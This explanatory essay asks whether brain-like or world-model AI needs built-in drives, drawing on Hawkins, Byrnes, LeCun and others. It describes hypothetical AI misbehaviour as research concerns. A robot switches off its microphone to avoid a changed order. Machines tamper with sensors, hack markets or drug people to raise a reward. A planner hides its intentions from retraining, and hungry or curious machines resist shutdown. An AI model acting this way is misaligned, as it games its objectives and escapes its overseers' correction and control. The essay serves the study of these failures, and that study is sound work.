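Monty's goal states count as goals, since the software calculates where the sensor should be, in this case at the handle, and then moves it there. So a system that only models objects already has goals, though they are modest and last only until it has identified the object.

Nothing in the 2025 tests rewarded Monty for reaching these locations. The engineers wrote the hypothesis-testing policy in advance, and it works on a new object without further training. It resembles curiosity in that it sends the sensor wherever the next reading should settle the most doubt, but it involves no reward or discomfort. Monty therefore supports Hawkins's claim that a modelling system needs nothing like hunger or fear, but not the stronger claim that such a system needs no goals at all.

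The goals also made little difference in the tests. Adding the hypothesis-testing policy to curve-following raised the finger-like sensor's accuracy from 95.6% to 96.4% and cut the median number of steps from 30 to 28. Leadholm and colleagues expect deliberate movement to matter more as tasks get harder, which seems right. A mug is so small that a sensor following its edges will soon reach the handle anyway, but a chemist with a million possible compounds to test can't rely on running into the right one. The test results are therefore weak evidence that a modelling system can nearly do without goals.

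They compare Monty to the rats that the psychologist Edward Tolman studied in the first half of the 20th century. The rats explored a maze with no food in it, and when Tolman later added food, they quickly used what they had learned. The comparison is useful but limited, because although the rats learned without a food reward, they presumably still had curiosity and fear while they explored.

Monty's developers plan to give it larger purposes eventually. Clay and colleagues describe how a later version could break a big task into small ones. The task would start from what they call an "innate requirement", such as a person's wish for more energy. One learning module, which models alertness, would set the goal of making coffee. A second would work out where to go in the kitchen, a third how to operate the coffee machine, and so on, until the goals were simple enough for the motor system. The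 models supply every step except the original wish for more energy, which has to come from somewhere else. Clay and colleagues also say future versions will certainly use reinforcement learning, alongside other techniques. This is consistent with Hawkins's view, since he always expected designers to add motivations, and it means the interesting question is how they would do it.

### Is there an old brain and a new brain?

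Many neuroscientists would object to how Hawkins divides the brain in the first place. His "old brain" and "new brain" resemble Paul MacLean's triune brain theory from the 1960s. MacLean pictured a reptile's brain at the core, an early mammal's brain around it and the neocortex on top, each layer newer than the one beneath it. Specialists in brain evolution have largely rejected this picture, including in a paper titled *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside*.

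Hawkins writes that a crocodile's brain is roughly like ours but "without a proper neocortex". However, crocodiles and birds have a pallium, the region from which the neocortex develops in mammals. In work published in 2019, the neuroscientist Paul Cisek traced the pallium back to the earliest vertebrate brains. So evolution produced the neocortex by enlarging and reorganising existing tissue, not by adding a thinking layer to a finished reptile brain. Crows solve difficult problems with a pallium that lacks the neocortex's layers.

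The neocortex also depends heavily on other regions, including the thalamus, the basal ganglia and the hippocampus, which is important for memory. The professor who couldn't discover the card-sorting rule had his strokes in the basal ganglia, not the cortex. A machine that copied only the neocortex might therefore lack both the drives and some abilities that matter for intelligence.

Steven Byrnes thinks Hawkins is wrong about evolution but right about what matters for machines. Byrnes divides the brain by how its parts get their abilities, not by their evolutionary age. One set of parts, which includes the neocortex, the hippocampus and much of the basal ganglia, starts out untrained and learns during life. The hypothalamus and brainstem come with their functions largely built in and supply the drives.

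This answers most of the objection to Hawkins's argument, which requires that the parts of the brain that learn a model be separable from the parts that supply drives, not that the neocortex be evolutionarily new. The Thousand Brains Project is already working on something closer to Byrnes's version. It intends its learning modules to do the work of both the hippocampus and the neocortex, and the motor system in Monty, its software, stands in for regions below the cortex.

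### Why a useful machine needs a Judge

Hawkins acknowledges that a machine with no motivation would be of little use for work such as construction. If people sent robots to Mars to build a colony, he writes, they wouldn't want to find the robots lying in the sun all day. He explains how motivation works in a person with an imaginary conversation between an older part of the brain and the neocortex. The older part is hungry. The neocortex reports two places that had food in the past, one along a river and the other across a field where tigers live. The mention of tigers alarms the older part, which tells the neocortex to drop the second option.

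Byrnes turned this story into a design in 2021. The artificial neocortex proposes plans, and a second component, which he calls the Judge, scores them as good or bad. He then asked what engineers would put in the Judge for the robots on Mars.

If the Judge were intelligent enough to understand a colony, it would need motivations of its own, and engineers would have the same problem again. Byrnes therefore assumes that it is a fairly simple program. But a simple program can't be written to cover everything that building a colony involves. For example, the robots might need to build a machine to supply oxygen and run out of lubricant for one of its gears. The neocortex would have to think of ways to get more, and the Judge would have to favour the promising ideas even though it has no concept of a lubricant.

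Byrnes's solution is to let value spread backwards from the final goal. The Judge starts with a high score for the finished colony. When the neocortex predicts that an oxygen machine will help to produce the colony, the Judge stores a good score for the pattern of activity that represents an oxygen machine. It can then pass some of that score to the gear, and from the gear to the lubricant. Byrnes believes the human brain does something similar, partly in the basal ganglia. Nobody has explained how to write the initial score for the colony.

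The Judge can go wrong in two ways. The first, which AI safety researchers call outer misalignment, is that its rule doesn't capture what the designers wanted. Suppose the engineers can't define a good colony, so they score the robots by how many habitats the sensors register as airtight. A clever enough system might get a higher score by tampering with the sensors than by sealing the habitats. Byrnes gives the example of a machine that runs a company and whose Judge scores only the share price. The machine makes good business decisions for a while, then learns to hack the stock exchange.

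In inner misalignment, the rule may be fine but the stored scores no longer match it. The robots might have stored such a high score for oxygen machines that they keep building them after the colony has plenty, much like the key-collecting agent. Byrnes's favourite example is Hawkins, who describes in *A Thousand Brains* how the neocortex can thwart the old brain and is in favour of doing so. Byrnes finds it odd that Hawkins wants to overrule his own built-in motivations but is so confident that a machine won't overrule the ones its engineers install.

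One possible reply is that engineers could build a more complex Judge, a neural network trained to recognise good and bad plans. Such a network might recognise patterns without having motivations. Byrnes accepts this as a possibility but doesn't know what examples they would train it on. Engineers can use thousands of pictures to train a network to recognise cats, but it is much harder to collect thousands of examples of a Mars colony that people would be happy with, or of a machine that cooperates when its owners want to change its goals.

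Hawkins also replies, more practically, that engineers will build in safety features. His car normally responds to his controls, but it brakes by itself if he is about to hit something. He also thinks a machine that pursues a harmful goal and can't be stopped is unlikely for two reasons. Somebody would have to design it to obey a first request and ignore all later ones, and it would need control of enough of the world's resources to defeat everyone who tried to stop it. Society already guards against people who might seize that much control, for example by requiring that several people take part in launching a nuclear missile.

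These precautions are sensible, and the second condition is a real obstacle for any machine, but the first is weaker than Hawkins thinks. Byrnes supposes that the coffee robot's owner is about to ask for tea instead. The robot's model predicts that it will stop fetching coffee once it hears the new order. The Judge still scores plans by whether coffee arrives, so it scores switching off the microphone above hearing the order, even though nobody designed the robot to ignore its owner. A braking system works partly because the car doesn't look for a way around it, but a machine like this one might look for a way around its safeguards.

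Hawkins may also have misread this worry. At a Numenta meeting in 2020, he commented on a book by Stuart Russell, the source of the coffee example. A user on Numenta's forum quotes him as attributing to Russell the view that a machine with any objective will always find a way to prevent people from stopping it. The user points out that this is too strong, because an objective such as doing whatever the human overseer wants might not have that effect. Byrnes agrees that engineers should aim for this kind of objective, but he says nobody yet knows how to write it into a Judge that doesn't understand what people want.

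Engineers could avoid the problem by leaving out the Judge and using the artificial neocortex only to answer questions, like the solar-cell machine that returns probabilities and stops. Byrnes once liked this idea but came to doubt that such a machine would be very capable, because he thinks people need reward even to choose their next thought. Monty is weak evidence against this view, since it chooses where to look without any reward. Clay and colleagues suggest that the same method could work on abstract problems, such as finding where two algorithms differ most, but so far it has only been used to tell apart objects such as mugs and soup cans.

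## Steven Byrnes's model of a brain-like learner with invented drives

Byrnes's doubts about an artificial neocortex without reward come from his model of how brains make decisions. Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety, sets out the model in a series of posts that he first published in 2022 and revised in January 2026. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes (2026) explains that the source code of a machine built on the brain's principles will have a slot for a reward function, where its builders can put whatever they like. He thinks the machine's motivations will depend mainly on that choice.

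### A part that learns and a part that steers

Byrnes calls the parts of the brain that start out untrained the learning subsystem. He says they "learn from scratch", meaning that their signals are no more useful than chance until learning improves them. An untrained neural network is similar, since its internal settings start out random and so do its answers. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (Byrnes, 2026), the learning subsystem consists of the cortex, the striatum (the input side of the basal ganglia) and the cerebellum, defined broadly enough to include the hippocampus and amygdala. By his estimate, it makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume. His earlier figure of 96% included the thalamus and another part of the basal ganglia, which he removed from the subsystem in 2024. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem.

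Genes still determine the learning subsystem's learning rules, its large-scale wiring and how fast each region learns, so it isn't a blank slate. The subsystem can even learn behaviour that people would call innate. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can recognize a good song but contains no instructions for singing one, so the bird has to find the song by trial and error.

The steering subsystem works more like tax software, with specific rules for specific situations. For instance, a mouse has a brainstem circuit that detects birds overhead and makes the mouse run. That circuit can't get its information from the visual cortex, because the cortex learns its own categories and no gene can specify in advance which neurons will represent a bird. So the steering subsystem has simpler senses of its own.

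The steering subsystem also sends rewards and other training signals to the learning subsystem. A squirrel's cortex and a person's may learn in much the same way, but the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts, while the person's brainstem rewards gaining status. Byrnes admits this is oversimplified.

### From the gym to the café

Suppose a woman thinks, "I'll go to the gym." In Byrnes's model, this is one of a vast number of thoughts her cortex could have produced. Hundreds or thousands of small circuits, which he calls Thought Assessors and places mostly in the striatum, then predict how the steering subsystem will respond to it. One predicts the thought's overall value, and others predict particular reactions, such as goosebumps, tears or the taste of something sweet.

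The steering subsystem combines these predictions with its own information about hunger, pain and so on. It can accept the predicted value or override it. Say the predicted value of the gym is −0.2, on a made-up scale from −1 to 1, and the steering subsystem accepts it. The cortex drops the thought and produces another, "I'll go to the café." This time the predictions are a value of 0.3 and a sweet taste. She hasn't eaten since breakfast, so the steering subsystem raises the value to 0.6. The thought persists, leads to thoughts about where she left her coat, and starts to control her muscles.

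The last step is learning. The Thought Assessor predicted 0.3 and the steering subsystem answered 0.6, so the circuit adjusts. A simple version of the rule would be:

new prediction = old prediction + learning rate × (steering subsystem's value − old prediction)

With a learning rate of 0.1, the café's predicted value rises to 0.33. The cortex also becomes more likely to produce similar thoughts in similar situations. If the woman arrives and finds the café closed, prediction error also updates her world model, which doesn't require reward.

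Byrnes presents most of this as his own belief, not as a consensus in neuroscience. Experiments support some parts of it. Recordings from the hippocampus suggest that rats at a fork in a maze imagine one route and then the other, which fits his claim that animals compare plans in sequence. In another experiment, rats learned to associate a cue with an unpleasantly salty taste. Once they were short of salt, they were drawn to the cue even though their past experience of it had all been bad, which supports the idea of an override.

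### Which drives could a machine do without?

Byrnes sorts possible drives into three classes.

| Class of drive | Examples | Does Byrnes expect it in brain-like machines? |
|---|---|---|
| Perhaps necessary for general intelligence | Curiosity; attention to people, language or technology; signals that help to set up the learning subsystem | Yes |
| The remaining human drives | Love, guilt, a sense of fairness, hunger, pain, disgust, awe | Only if researchers work out how they function and persuade developers to include them |
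| Drives that programmers invent | Raising a bank balance; inventing a better solar cell; doing what a supervisor wants | Yes, although nobody yet knows how to program the last one |

The argument for building in curiosity is that a machine starting from scratch cannot work out that exploring is useful, but a reward for novelty makes it explore anyway. Game-playing programs give this some support, because curiosity rewards helped them win a game that earlier programs had failed to win.

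Byrnes thinks programmers could probably switch the reward off later. By then, a machine trying to invent a better solar cell would have learned that following up odd results tends to produce better cells, so it would keep looking for surprises as an instrumental goal. Unlike the patients with auto-activation deficit, it would still have a working drive for better solar cells, which would give it a reason to explore. This prediction seems reasonable, but no such machine exists.

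Curiosity in this sense differs from self-supervised learning, because a system can learn from its prediction errors without seeking them out. A system driven to keep those errors small might do best by staying in a dark room all day, where there is little to predict, but few people want to do that.

Undirected curiosity would not be enough either. Byrnes imagines a machine that studies the shapes of clouds forever and ignores people and technology. The brainstem seems to direct newborns' attention to faces and speech, and he suspects a machine would need something similar, at least early on. This should be easy to build, since software can already tell speech from other sounds.

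Byrnes is much more confident that general intelligence doesn't need human social instincts. He argues that people with psychopathy, autism or schizophrenia and the patient SM can all be generally intelligent, although their social drives differ a great deal. This is good evidence that no single social drive is essential, but weaker evidence that a mind could do without all of them, because everyone in these groups has some. Byrnes remarks, for example, that the sociopaths he has known were more interested in manipulating people than in manipulating toys. People in these groups also learned language and science from people who mostly had the usual instincts.

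### Why the default would be non-human

Developers would include something like curiosity because the machine wouldn't work without it. They would leave out guilt and affection because nobody understands those drives well enough to program them. They would also invent new drives, because that is the obvious way to get a machine to do a job. Byrnes is sure that a researcher who had to build a money-making program would write a reward function involving a bank balance, which is unlike anything in the human brainstem. He expects the program to work well for a while and then find a shortcut, as in his share-price example.

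The field also has little practice at choosing rewards. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning spends a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be and nearly all the rest on how to maximise it. The choice is hard. For example, a reward function meant to penalise lying can do so only when somebody catches the lie, so it penalises getting caught instead.

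Byrnes's premises imply fairly easily that such machines would lack most human drives. His further claim, that they would try to escape human control, needs more support. Byrnes accepts that this isn't inevitable. The danger comes mainly from preferences about the distant future, and people developed science while having other kinds of preference as well. But he thinks developers could easily miss a problem. At present, when a program misbehaves, they turn it off, change the reward and train it again. A machine good enough at planning would expect this and might hide its intentions.

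Byrnes doubts that careful training can make up for a badly chosen reward, because a brain-like machine would keep learning after it left the laboratory. He compares its programmers to parents, whose influence often fades once a child has lived for years in a distant city. On this view, the machine would settle into whatever suited its reward function and its surroundings. But many adults keep the religion or manners they grew up with, so the comparison doesn't show that early training would have little effect.

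### Choosing the next thought

In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, Byrnes explains that he initially hoped for a safe machine that only predicts. He gave up that hope because he came to believe that general intelligence would probably need reinforcement learning too.

Prediction limits what a person can think, so someone looking at an empty desk can't believe they see a cat on it. But they could still recall a holiday, plan dinner or return to a problem at work, and even a perfect model of the world wouldn't determine which. Byrnes thinks people learn to choose thoughts the same way they learn to choose actions, through reward.

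A chemist trying to work out why her solar cells fail in damp air has learned over the years that it often helps to try a simpler case, or to ask what the failed samples have in common. According to Byrnes's model, reward has strengthened these habits of thought. A system that only predicts might have all her knowledge of chemistry but nothing to direct that knowledge at this problem rather than an unrelated one.

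Byrnes gives two more reasons for thinking that motivation can't come from a world model alone. The first is that MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned to play chess and Go, would, he says, produce random outputs forever if its reward were always zero. The second is that a world model contains only facts, and according to Hume's law, a principle in philosophy, people can't work out what they ought to do from facts alone.

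Byrnes thinks that basic sensory processing learns by prediction alone, and that reward trains the parts of the brain that make choices. *Reward Is Not Enough* explains why with the example of Ned, a man who has an unpleasant encounter with a spider. If that experience trained his visual system through reward, he might become less likely to recognise a moving black shape as a spider, and would then have no warning of a real one.

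The argument shows that a thinking system needs some way to choose what to work on next, and that accurate predictions alone don't provide one. But it only assumes that the system must learn to choose through reward. MuZero isn't a test of this assumption, because its designers built it as a reinforcement learner. Monty chooses where to look using a rule its engineers wrote. A network that predicts the writing of good chemists may learn their habits of thought as well as their chemistry.

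Byrnes agrees that language models get most of their abilities by imitating people in roughly this way, but he doubts that imitation can take them far beyond what people already know. If he is right, these models are reproducing choices that people learned to make through reward. He acknowledges that other researchers disagree with him about the need for reward. They include supporters of Microscope AI, a proposal to train a predictor and then examine what it has learned instead of letting it act.

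Even if thinking needs reward, the reward could be narrow. Engineers might reward a system only for reducing its uncertainty about the question it is working on. Such a system would have a goal, but nothing like hunger or pride. So the argument is a serious problem for a machine with no goals, but much less of a problem for one with nonhuman goals.

### How many training signals did evolution supply?

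Adam Marblestone, who works on both AI and neuroscience, makes a related case in an essay for Asterisk. He thinks AI researchers have largely mastered how to design networks and how to make them learn, but have hardly explored what to train them on. In 2016 he proposed that evolution gave the brain many specific training signals. Survival itself would be a useless signal, since an animal can't learn from its own death. Animals instead get rewards for food, warmth, play and exploration, and other signals help them learn what their particular species needs.

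Marblestone finds Byrnes's model attractive because it explains how such simple signals could produce complicated motives. For example, Marblestone might feel ashamed after making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. The hypothalamus has no neurons for "scientist", but a Thought Assessor starts with inputs from many neurons in the learning subsystem and keeps those that help it predict an innate reaction. Over the years, the neurons that represent admired colleagues could become some of its best predictors of shame. Laughter may develop in a similar way, from a baby's response to tickling, which is slightly alarming but safe, to an adult's response to a joke.

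He cites several findings in support:

- In 2023 Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This is what one would expect if evolution had put most of its detailed instructions there. But those regions also run breathing, sleep and many reflexes, which could account for some of the variety.
- Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the brain area where flies learn associations. This is better evidence for many separate training signals.
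- Young songbirds memorise an adult's song and then practise it. Some of their dopamine neurons respond to how close each note comes to the memorised version. When the bird sings to a mate, the error signals stop.

The songbird result is the most interesting of these for Byrnes's model because it shows that a reward can depend on something the animal has learned, in this case another bird's song. So a brain's reward function is more than a fixed list of good and bad things, and a programmer who wanted to copy it would have to copy how it uses what the animal learns.

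Marblestone's case also raises a difficulty for leaving most drives out. If learning useful skills within one lifetime depends on many signals, general intelligence may need more of them than curiosity and an interest in speech. Byrnes could reply that most of these signals teach skills that matter only to one species, such as burying nuts. There is also some evidence that a few simple cues can support a lot of learning. A 2012 computer model by Shimon Ullman and colleagues started with a detector for one object setting another in motion. It used the detector to learn what hands look like, and then used hands to learn where people were looking. Nobody knows how many such cues a machine would need, and Marblestone says that Byrnes's theory is far from validated in its details.

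### Does the cortex start from nothing?

Newborns provide some of the most direct evidence for learning from scratch. If the cortex is useless at first, a newborn's useful behaviour must come from other parts of the brain. Byrnes cites a 2023 review by Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph, who argue that the cortex doesn't control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and only gradually takes over during the first year and beyond. But studies of babies are hard to interpret. Researchers have argued for decades about whether newborns really imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue, since flashing lights and bursts of music also make them stick out theirs. By three months, a baby has had about four million waking seconds in which to learn, so abilities seen at that age may not be innate.

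Another argument starts from Mountcastle's disputed proposal that all parts of the cortex do the same basic job. If they do, the parts that handle vision, language and planning presumably differ because of what each one learns.

Byrnes also points to wiring that looks random at a small scale. The human cerebellum has about 50 billion tiny granule cells, which mix incoming signals in many combinations. The genome holds under eight billion bits, so it can't list each cell's connections. Even genetically identical fruit flies differ in the wiring of a similar structure. If the mixing is random, the next stage has to learn how to use the result. This argument is strong for the cerebellum but weaker for the cortex.

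A commenter on Byrnes's post asks why evolution would leave the cortex to discover edges when edges have been around for as long as eyes. The commenter notes that connections between layers of the cortex follow specific patterns, and that the cortex contains orderly maps of the senses that look alike in species whose ancestors separated as much as 64 million years ago. Neurons in the visual cortex also respond to lines at particular angles in animals that have never seen anything.

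Byrnes can explain some of this as learning before birth. Waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina before the eyes open and might serve as practice data. That could be true, but it makes his hypothesis harder to test, because almost any newborn ability could then count as learned. He admits that his confidence comes mostly from how well the idea has helped him explain other facts about the brain, which isn't independent evidence. Many evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, would reject his hypothesis because they think evolution equipped the cortex with specialised abilities.

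The dispute may matter less for the question of motivation than it seems to, because an innate ability to detect edges would not give the cortex any motivations. Innate preferences in the cortex, such as for company over solitude, would be a bigger problem for Byrnes's argument. He notes that the small groups of cells found so far to control parenting, aggression and sociability in rodents are in the hypothalamus.

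### Can engineers separate thinking from feeling?

Some critics think the brain mixes knowledge and feeling too thoroughly to separate them. A contributor to a Numenta forum thread, *The Thousand Brains Theory*, points out that the hippocampus connects the cortex with regions involved in emotion, and argues that people store each experience together with how it felt. On this view, judgement is the accumulated result of those feelings, and people feel that something is bad before they reason about it. The contributor adds that people without a working amygdala show very poor judgement, a claim that SM's case partly supports.

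This is a good objection to the picture of a thinking cortex with a few primitive urges underneath it. It is weaker against Byrnes's model, because he also thinks people evaluate every thought as they have it, and he compares the two subsystems to interlocking gears in one machine. He believes engineers can change the reward function, but not that they can remove it and leave the rest running normally.

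The boundary is less clear than the names suggest. When a reader asked whether curiosity might come from the organisation of the cortex, Byrnes replied that signals from the cortex certainly feed into the calculation of reward. He added that if a connection between the cortex and the brainstem does something important, attributing it to one or the other is somewhat arbitrary. A machine's designers could make the boundary sharper by keeping the reward calculation in separate code, but they would still have to discover which of the signals that cross the boundary in a brain are necessary for learning.

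A related objection is that intelligence requires a body, and perhaps the needs that come with one. Byrnes mentions Christopher Nolan, an acclaimed Irish author and poet who had quadriplegia all his life. Nolan's example shows that a person can develop a rich intellect with very little control over his body, but he could still feel hunger and pain. Byrnes replies that if hormones or a body turn out to matter, engineers can simulate them or build a robot.

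## Machines given built-in needs, from LeCun's architecture to artificial hunger

Byrnes lets the builders of his brain-like machine choose its drives. Yann LeCun proposes some drives for machines in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), which describes a robot that is uncomfortable when its battery runs low or something strikes it, and that might also enjoy new situations and human company. He calls the work a position paper and says that other people had already formulated almost all of its ideas, so his contribution is to combine them into one design.

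| Module | What it does |
|---|---|
| Perception | Estimates the current state of the world from the sensors |
| World model | Fills in what the sensors miss and predicts the results of possible actions |
| Actor | Proposes sequences of actions |
| Intrinsic cost | Computes the machine's discomfort, using rules that its designers fixed |
| Critic | Learns to predict future discomfort |
| Short-term memory | Stores past, present and predicted states with the discomfort in each |
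| Configurator | Sets up the other modules for the task at hand |

The machine acts to keep its average discomfort low. The intrinsic cost is a weighted sum of separate drives, for example:

intrinsic cost = *u*₁ × hunger + *u*₂ × pain + *u*₃ × boredom + …

In LeCun's architecture, the module for built-in needs could represent hunger by a battery reading and pain by the force on the robot's joints. LeCun compares this module to the amygdala. He insists that it must not learn or be modifiable from outside, because the machine's behaviour might then drift.

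However, the configurator sets the weights *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on, so that the machine can concentrate on different things at different times. This makes the drives less fixed than they sound. A robot that finds human pain unpleasant would hardly act on that feeling if the configurator had set its weight near zero. Designers would have to limit the configurator as well as lock the drives.

The critic learns by looking up an old state in the memory, along with the discomfort that followed, and adjusting its prediction to match. After a few bad experiences, a robot's critic might predict discomfort whenever the robot is far from a charger with a low battery. Byrnes's Thought Assessors do much the same job in his model of the brain.

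### How the machine would plan

Suppose a hospital robot has to take clean sheets to a distant ward and has 20% of its charge left. One cycle of planning has seven steps:

1. The perception module estimates where the robot is, what it is carrying and how much charge remains.
2. The actor proposes going straight to the ward.
3. The world model predicts what would happen at each stage. The robot would arrive with 4% of its charge.
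4. The intrinsic cost and the critic score every predicted state, and the scores add up to, say, 30. Most of that comes from the nearly empty battery.
5. The actor looks for a cheaper plan. Stopping at a charger on the way brings the total down to 12.
6. The robot carries out only the first part of the new plan, and then starts again with fresh observations.
7. The memory stores what happened, for training the critic later.

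LeCun makes every module differentiable, so the robot can calculate how a small change in an action would change the total score. It can then improve the plan by adjusting it in whichever direction lowers the score.

This kind of planning is slow, and the robot has only one world model, so it can plan only one difficult task at a time. LeCun therefore adds a faster network that learns to copy the finished plans. Once the robot has planned the trip to the ward often enough, it could make the trip without planning, as an experienced driver changes gear without thinking.

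The procedure would work equally well without animal needs. An engineer could replace hunger with the shortfall in a solar cell's efficiency without changing any of the seven steps. LeCun includes hunger and curiosity for practical reasons. A robot that ignores its battery will stop working, and one that seeks out new situations gives its world model more varied examples to learn from.

### A robot arm that plans without hunger

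LeCun considers the world model the hardest part of the design. Much of what happens in the world is unpredictable, and much of that doesn't matter. No system could predict the position of every leaf on a tree on a windy day, and a robot driving past doesn't need that prediction.

His solution is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, called an encoder, turns the visible part of the video into a list of numbers that summarises it. Another encoder does the same for the part that is hidden or still to come. A third network, the predictor, predicts the second summary from the first. Because the system never predicts the picture itself, the encoders can leave out the leaves and still record that there is a tree.

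This creates a new problem called collapse. If the encoders produced the same summary for every video, the predictor would always be right and the system would have learned nothing. Researchers prevent this in several ways. Randall Balestriero and LeCun's *LeJEPA* (2025), for instance, adds a training rule that forces the summaries to spread out.

The best-known test of the idea on a robot is *V-JEPA 2*, which Mido Assran and colleagues at Meta published in June 2025. They first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video. They then used less than 62 hours of robot arm recordings to train a predictor of how the arm's movements would change the scene. They used the combined system to control arms in two laboratories that had contributed none of the training data.

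The researchers gave the arm a picture of the result they wanted, such as a cup in a new place. The system predicted the summary that each of many possible movements would lead to, and chose the movement whose summary was closest to the picture's. The arm picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. An earlier robot-control system, Octo, succeeded in 15% of trials with the cup and 10% with the box. Choosing each movement took about 16 seconds, compared with about four minutes for another world model that predicted video.

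The 80% result is impressive for an arm in an unfamiliar laboratory, but people did some of the planning. For these tasks, the researchers also had to supply pictures of the intermediate stages, such as the cup in the gripper. The system was sensitive to the camera's position too, and they tried several before finding one that worked.

The arm also had no intrinsic cost, nothing like hunger or boredom. Its only measure of success was the distance between its prediction and an image someone supplied. *V-JEPA 2* is therefore evidence for LeCun's world model but provides very little evidence about the drives he proposes. It also slightly supports Hawkins's view, because the network learned a good deal about how objects move without wanting anything.

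LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs in Paris to build systems around world models. The company announced about $1 billion in funding in March 2026.

### Horns, claws and the wish to dominate

LeCun doesn't expect a machine with drives to want power. He and Tony Zador explained why in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article that started the argument with Stuart Russell about the coffee robot. They think people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our history. Humans descend from primates that competed for rank, and clever ones often won. But LeCun and Zador see intelligence as a tool, like horns or sharp claws, and having horns doesn't make an animal want to rule others.

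According to LeCun and Zador, evolution gave animals an instinct to survive long before it gave any of them much intelligence. Machines haven't gone through natural selection, so they needn't have this instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. LeCun and Zador worried much more about people using AI as a weapon.

This argument is persuasive about dominance as an end in itself. A robot with terms for battery charge and joint strain has no term for rank, and it would be odd if one appeared by itself. The claim about survival is harder to reconcile with what LeCun proposed three years later. Designers who make a robot uncomfortable when its battery is low and when something damages it have already given it much of a survival instinct.

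Byrnes objects to the 2022 design because a hungry machine would have a reason to stop people from cutting off its power, and a curious one would have a reason to resist being shut in a room. Engineers could leave out hunger and pain, but he suspects that curiosity is necessary. Even a machine that only wanted to invent a better solar cell would have reasons to stay switched on. Byrnes thinks people who feel hunger and pain can still be pleasant colleagues because most of them also care about others for their own sake. Sociopaths, who lack this concern, also get hungry, and they don't become kind when others treat them kindly.

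### A frozen score for human happiness

LeCun's paper includes social drives. The robot might find people's praise rewarding and their pain unpleasant, and might feel good when it perceives joy in people nearby. Hunger is easy to program because the robot can read its battery level. It has no comparable way to measure happiness, and the paper describes the social drives in only a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how engineers would build them.

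In his version, people watch video from the robot's cameras and rate things like how happy the humans look, whether they are praising the robot, and whether they are in pain. Engineers train a network to give the same ratings, freeze it so that it can't change, and install it in the intrinsic cost. The planner then searches for actions that will produce the highest possible score.

But the highest score may not come from happy people. Byrnes imagines a machine that straps people to beds and gives them an endless supply of heroin while they deliriously keep thanking it. He accepts that the machine wouldn't necessarily want this, but thinks some failure of this general kind would be pretty likely.

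In a stranger case, the machine discovers that watching films of happy people raises its score, so it starts editing its own. While adjusting the settings, it finds a peculiar texture that makes the score rise sharply, although a person would see only a badly edited film. Image-recognition networks make similar mistakes. Small, carefully chosen changes to a photograph can make them name the wrong object with great confidence. In most uses, someone has to search for such a picture deliberately, but this machine's own planner would be searching for one all the time.

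The critic has a similar weakness. It learns from past situations, but a clever machine will generate plans unlike anything in its past. If the critic wrongly gives one of these plans a very high score, the machine will treat it as a very good plan.

One reply is that Byrnes's version gets a detail of LeCun's design wrong, because the intrinsic cost could use the world model's description of the situation instead of raw video. A film of happy people and a room full of happy people should look different in that description. This would help with the films but not with the people strapped to the beds, because they are actually there and saying thank you.

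The reply also creates a problem, because the world model keeps learning. The numbers it uses to represent a smiling person this year may represent something else next year, but a frozen score would still be calculated as if they had their old meaning. Engineers could freeze that part of the world model as well, which would stop it from improving, or keep retraining the score, which would then no longer be the unchangeable module that LeCun wanted.

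Byrnes thinks a solution exists, because most human brains contain one. He guesses that the brain's equivalent of the intrinsic cost would take hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of code, but nobody knows how to write them. If he is right, engineers who followed LeCun's plan today could fairly easily give a machine artificial hunger, but whatever they called artificial kindness would not make it kind.

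### Does intelligence require something to lose?

LeCun sees needs as a convenient way to direct an intelligent machine. Other researchers think a machine without needs would not be properly intelligent.

Antonio Damasio, who gave bodily feeling a central role in human decisions, extended the idea to robots in 2019 when he and Kingson Man argued in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* that a robot should have a body that can come to harm. Homeostasis is how a living thing keeps its temperature, blood sugar and other conditions within safe limits. Most robots are tough and have no such limits to maintain, so nothing that happens matters to them. Man and Damasio proposed building robots from soft materials full of sensors, which would detect a cut or a tear as well as a total breakdown. A machine that had to keep itself in good condition would have its own reason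 to prefer some outcomes to others. They suggested that its internal states might come to resemble feelings, and that a robot that also registered the feelings of others might behave well towards them.

Man and Damasio later tested a small version of the idea with Hartmut Neven, in *Need is all you need* (2022). They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and pictures of clothes. Recognising some classes of picture raised the network's learning rate and recognising others lowered it, so a mistake could damage its ability to learn. When they kept changing which label went with which kind of picture, this vulnerable network adapted better than an ordinary one, and its advantage was greatest when the changes came fastest.

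The experiment is ingenious, but it doesn't show that a learner needs to be vulnerable. The benefit may have come simply from a learning rate that changed at the right moments, and an engineer could write a rule for that directly.

In *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) list "core directives" among the components of true intelligence because they think a system's directives shape how it organizes what it learns. On this view, two robots could spend a year in the same kitchen, one built to clean it and the other to cook, and organize the same facts differently. That seems likely, but they have not built such a system, and the claim would show only that drives influence knowledge. *V-JEPA 2* learned a usable model of moving objects from video with no directive except to predict.

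The most detailed theory of this kind is Psi, by the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner. Its agents have a small set of needs, including energy, bodily safety, company, competence and certainty. Joscha Bach developed the theory into a computer architecture called MicroPsi, and others built another version, OpenPsi. *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (Mikeda and Goertzel, 2026) proposes adapting it to machines that talk.

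In their design, each need has a target, and the further the agent is from the target, the stronger its urge:

urge = importance of the need × *f*(target − current level)

The function *f* can be nearly flat for small gaps and then rise steeply, so that slight loneliness would barely affect the agent but severe loneliness would outweigh most other considerations.

Psi separates these needs, which determine what the agent pursues, from modulators such as arousal and attention to detail, which determine how the agent pursues it. An agent that urgently needs energy might perceive the world coarsely and act fast, but with plenty of energy it would examine its surroundings and plan.

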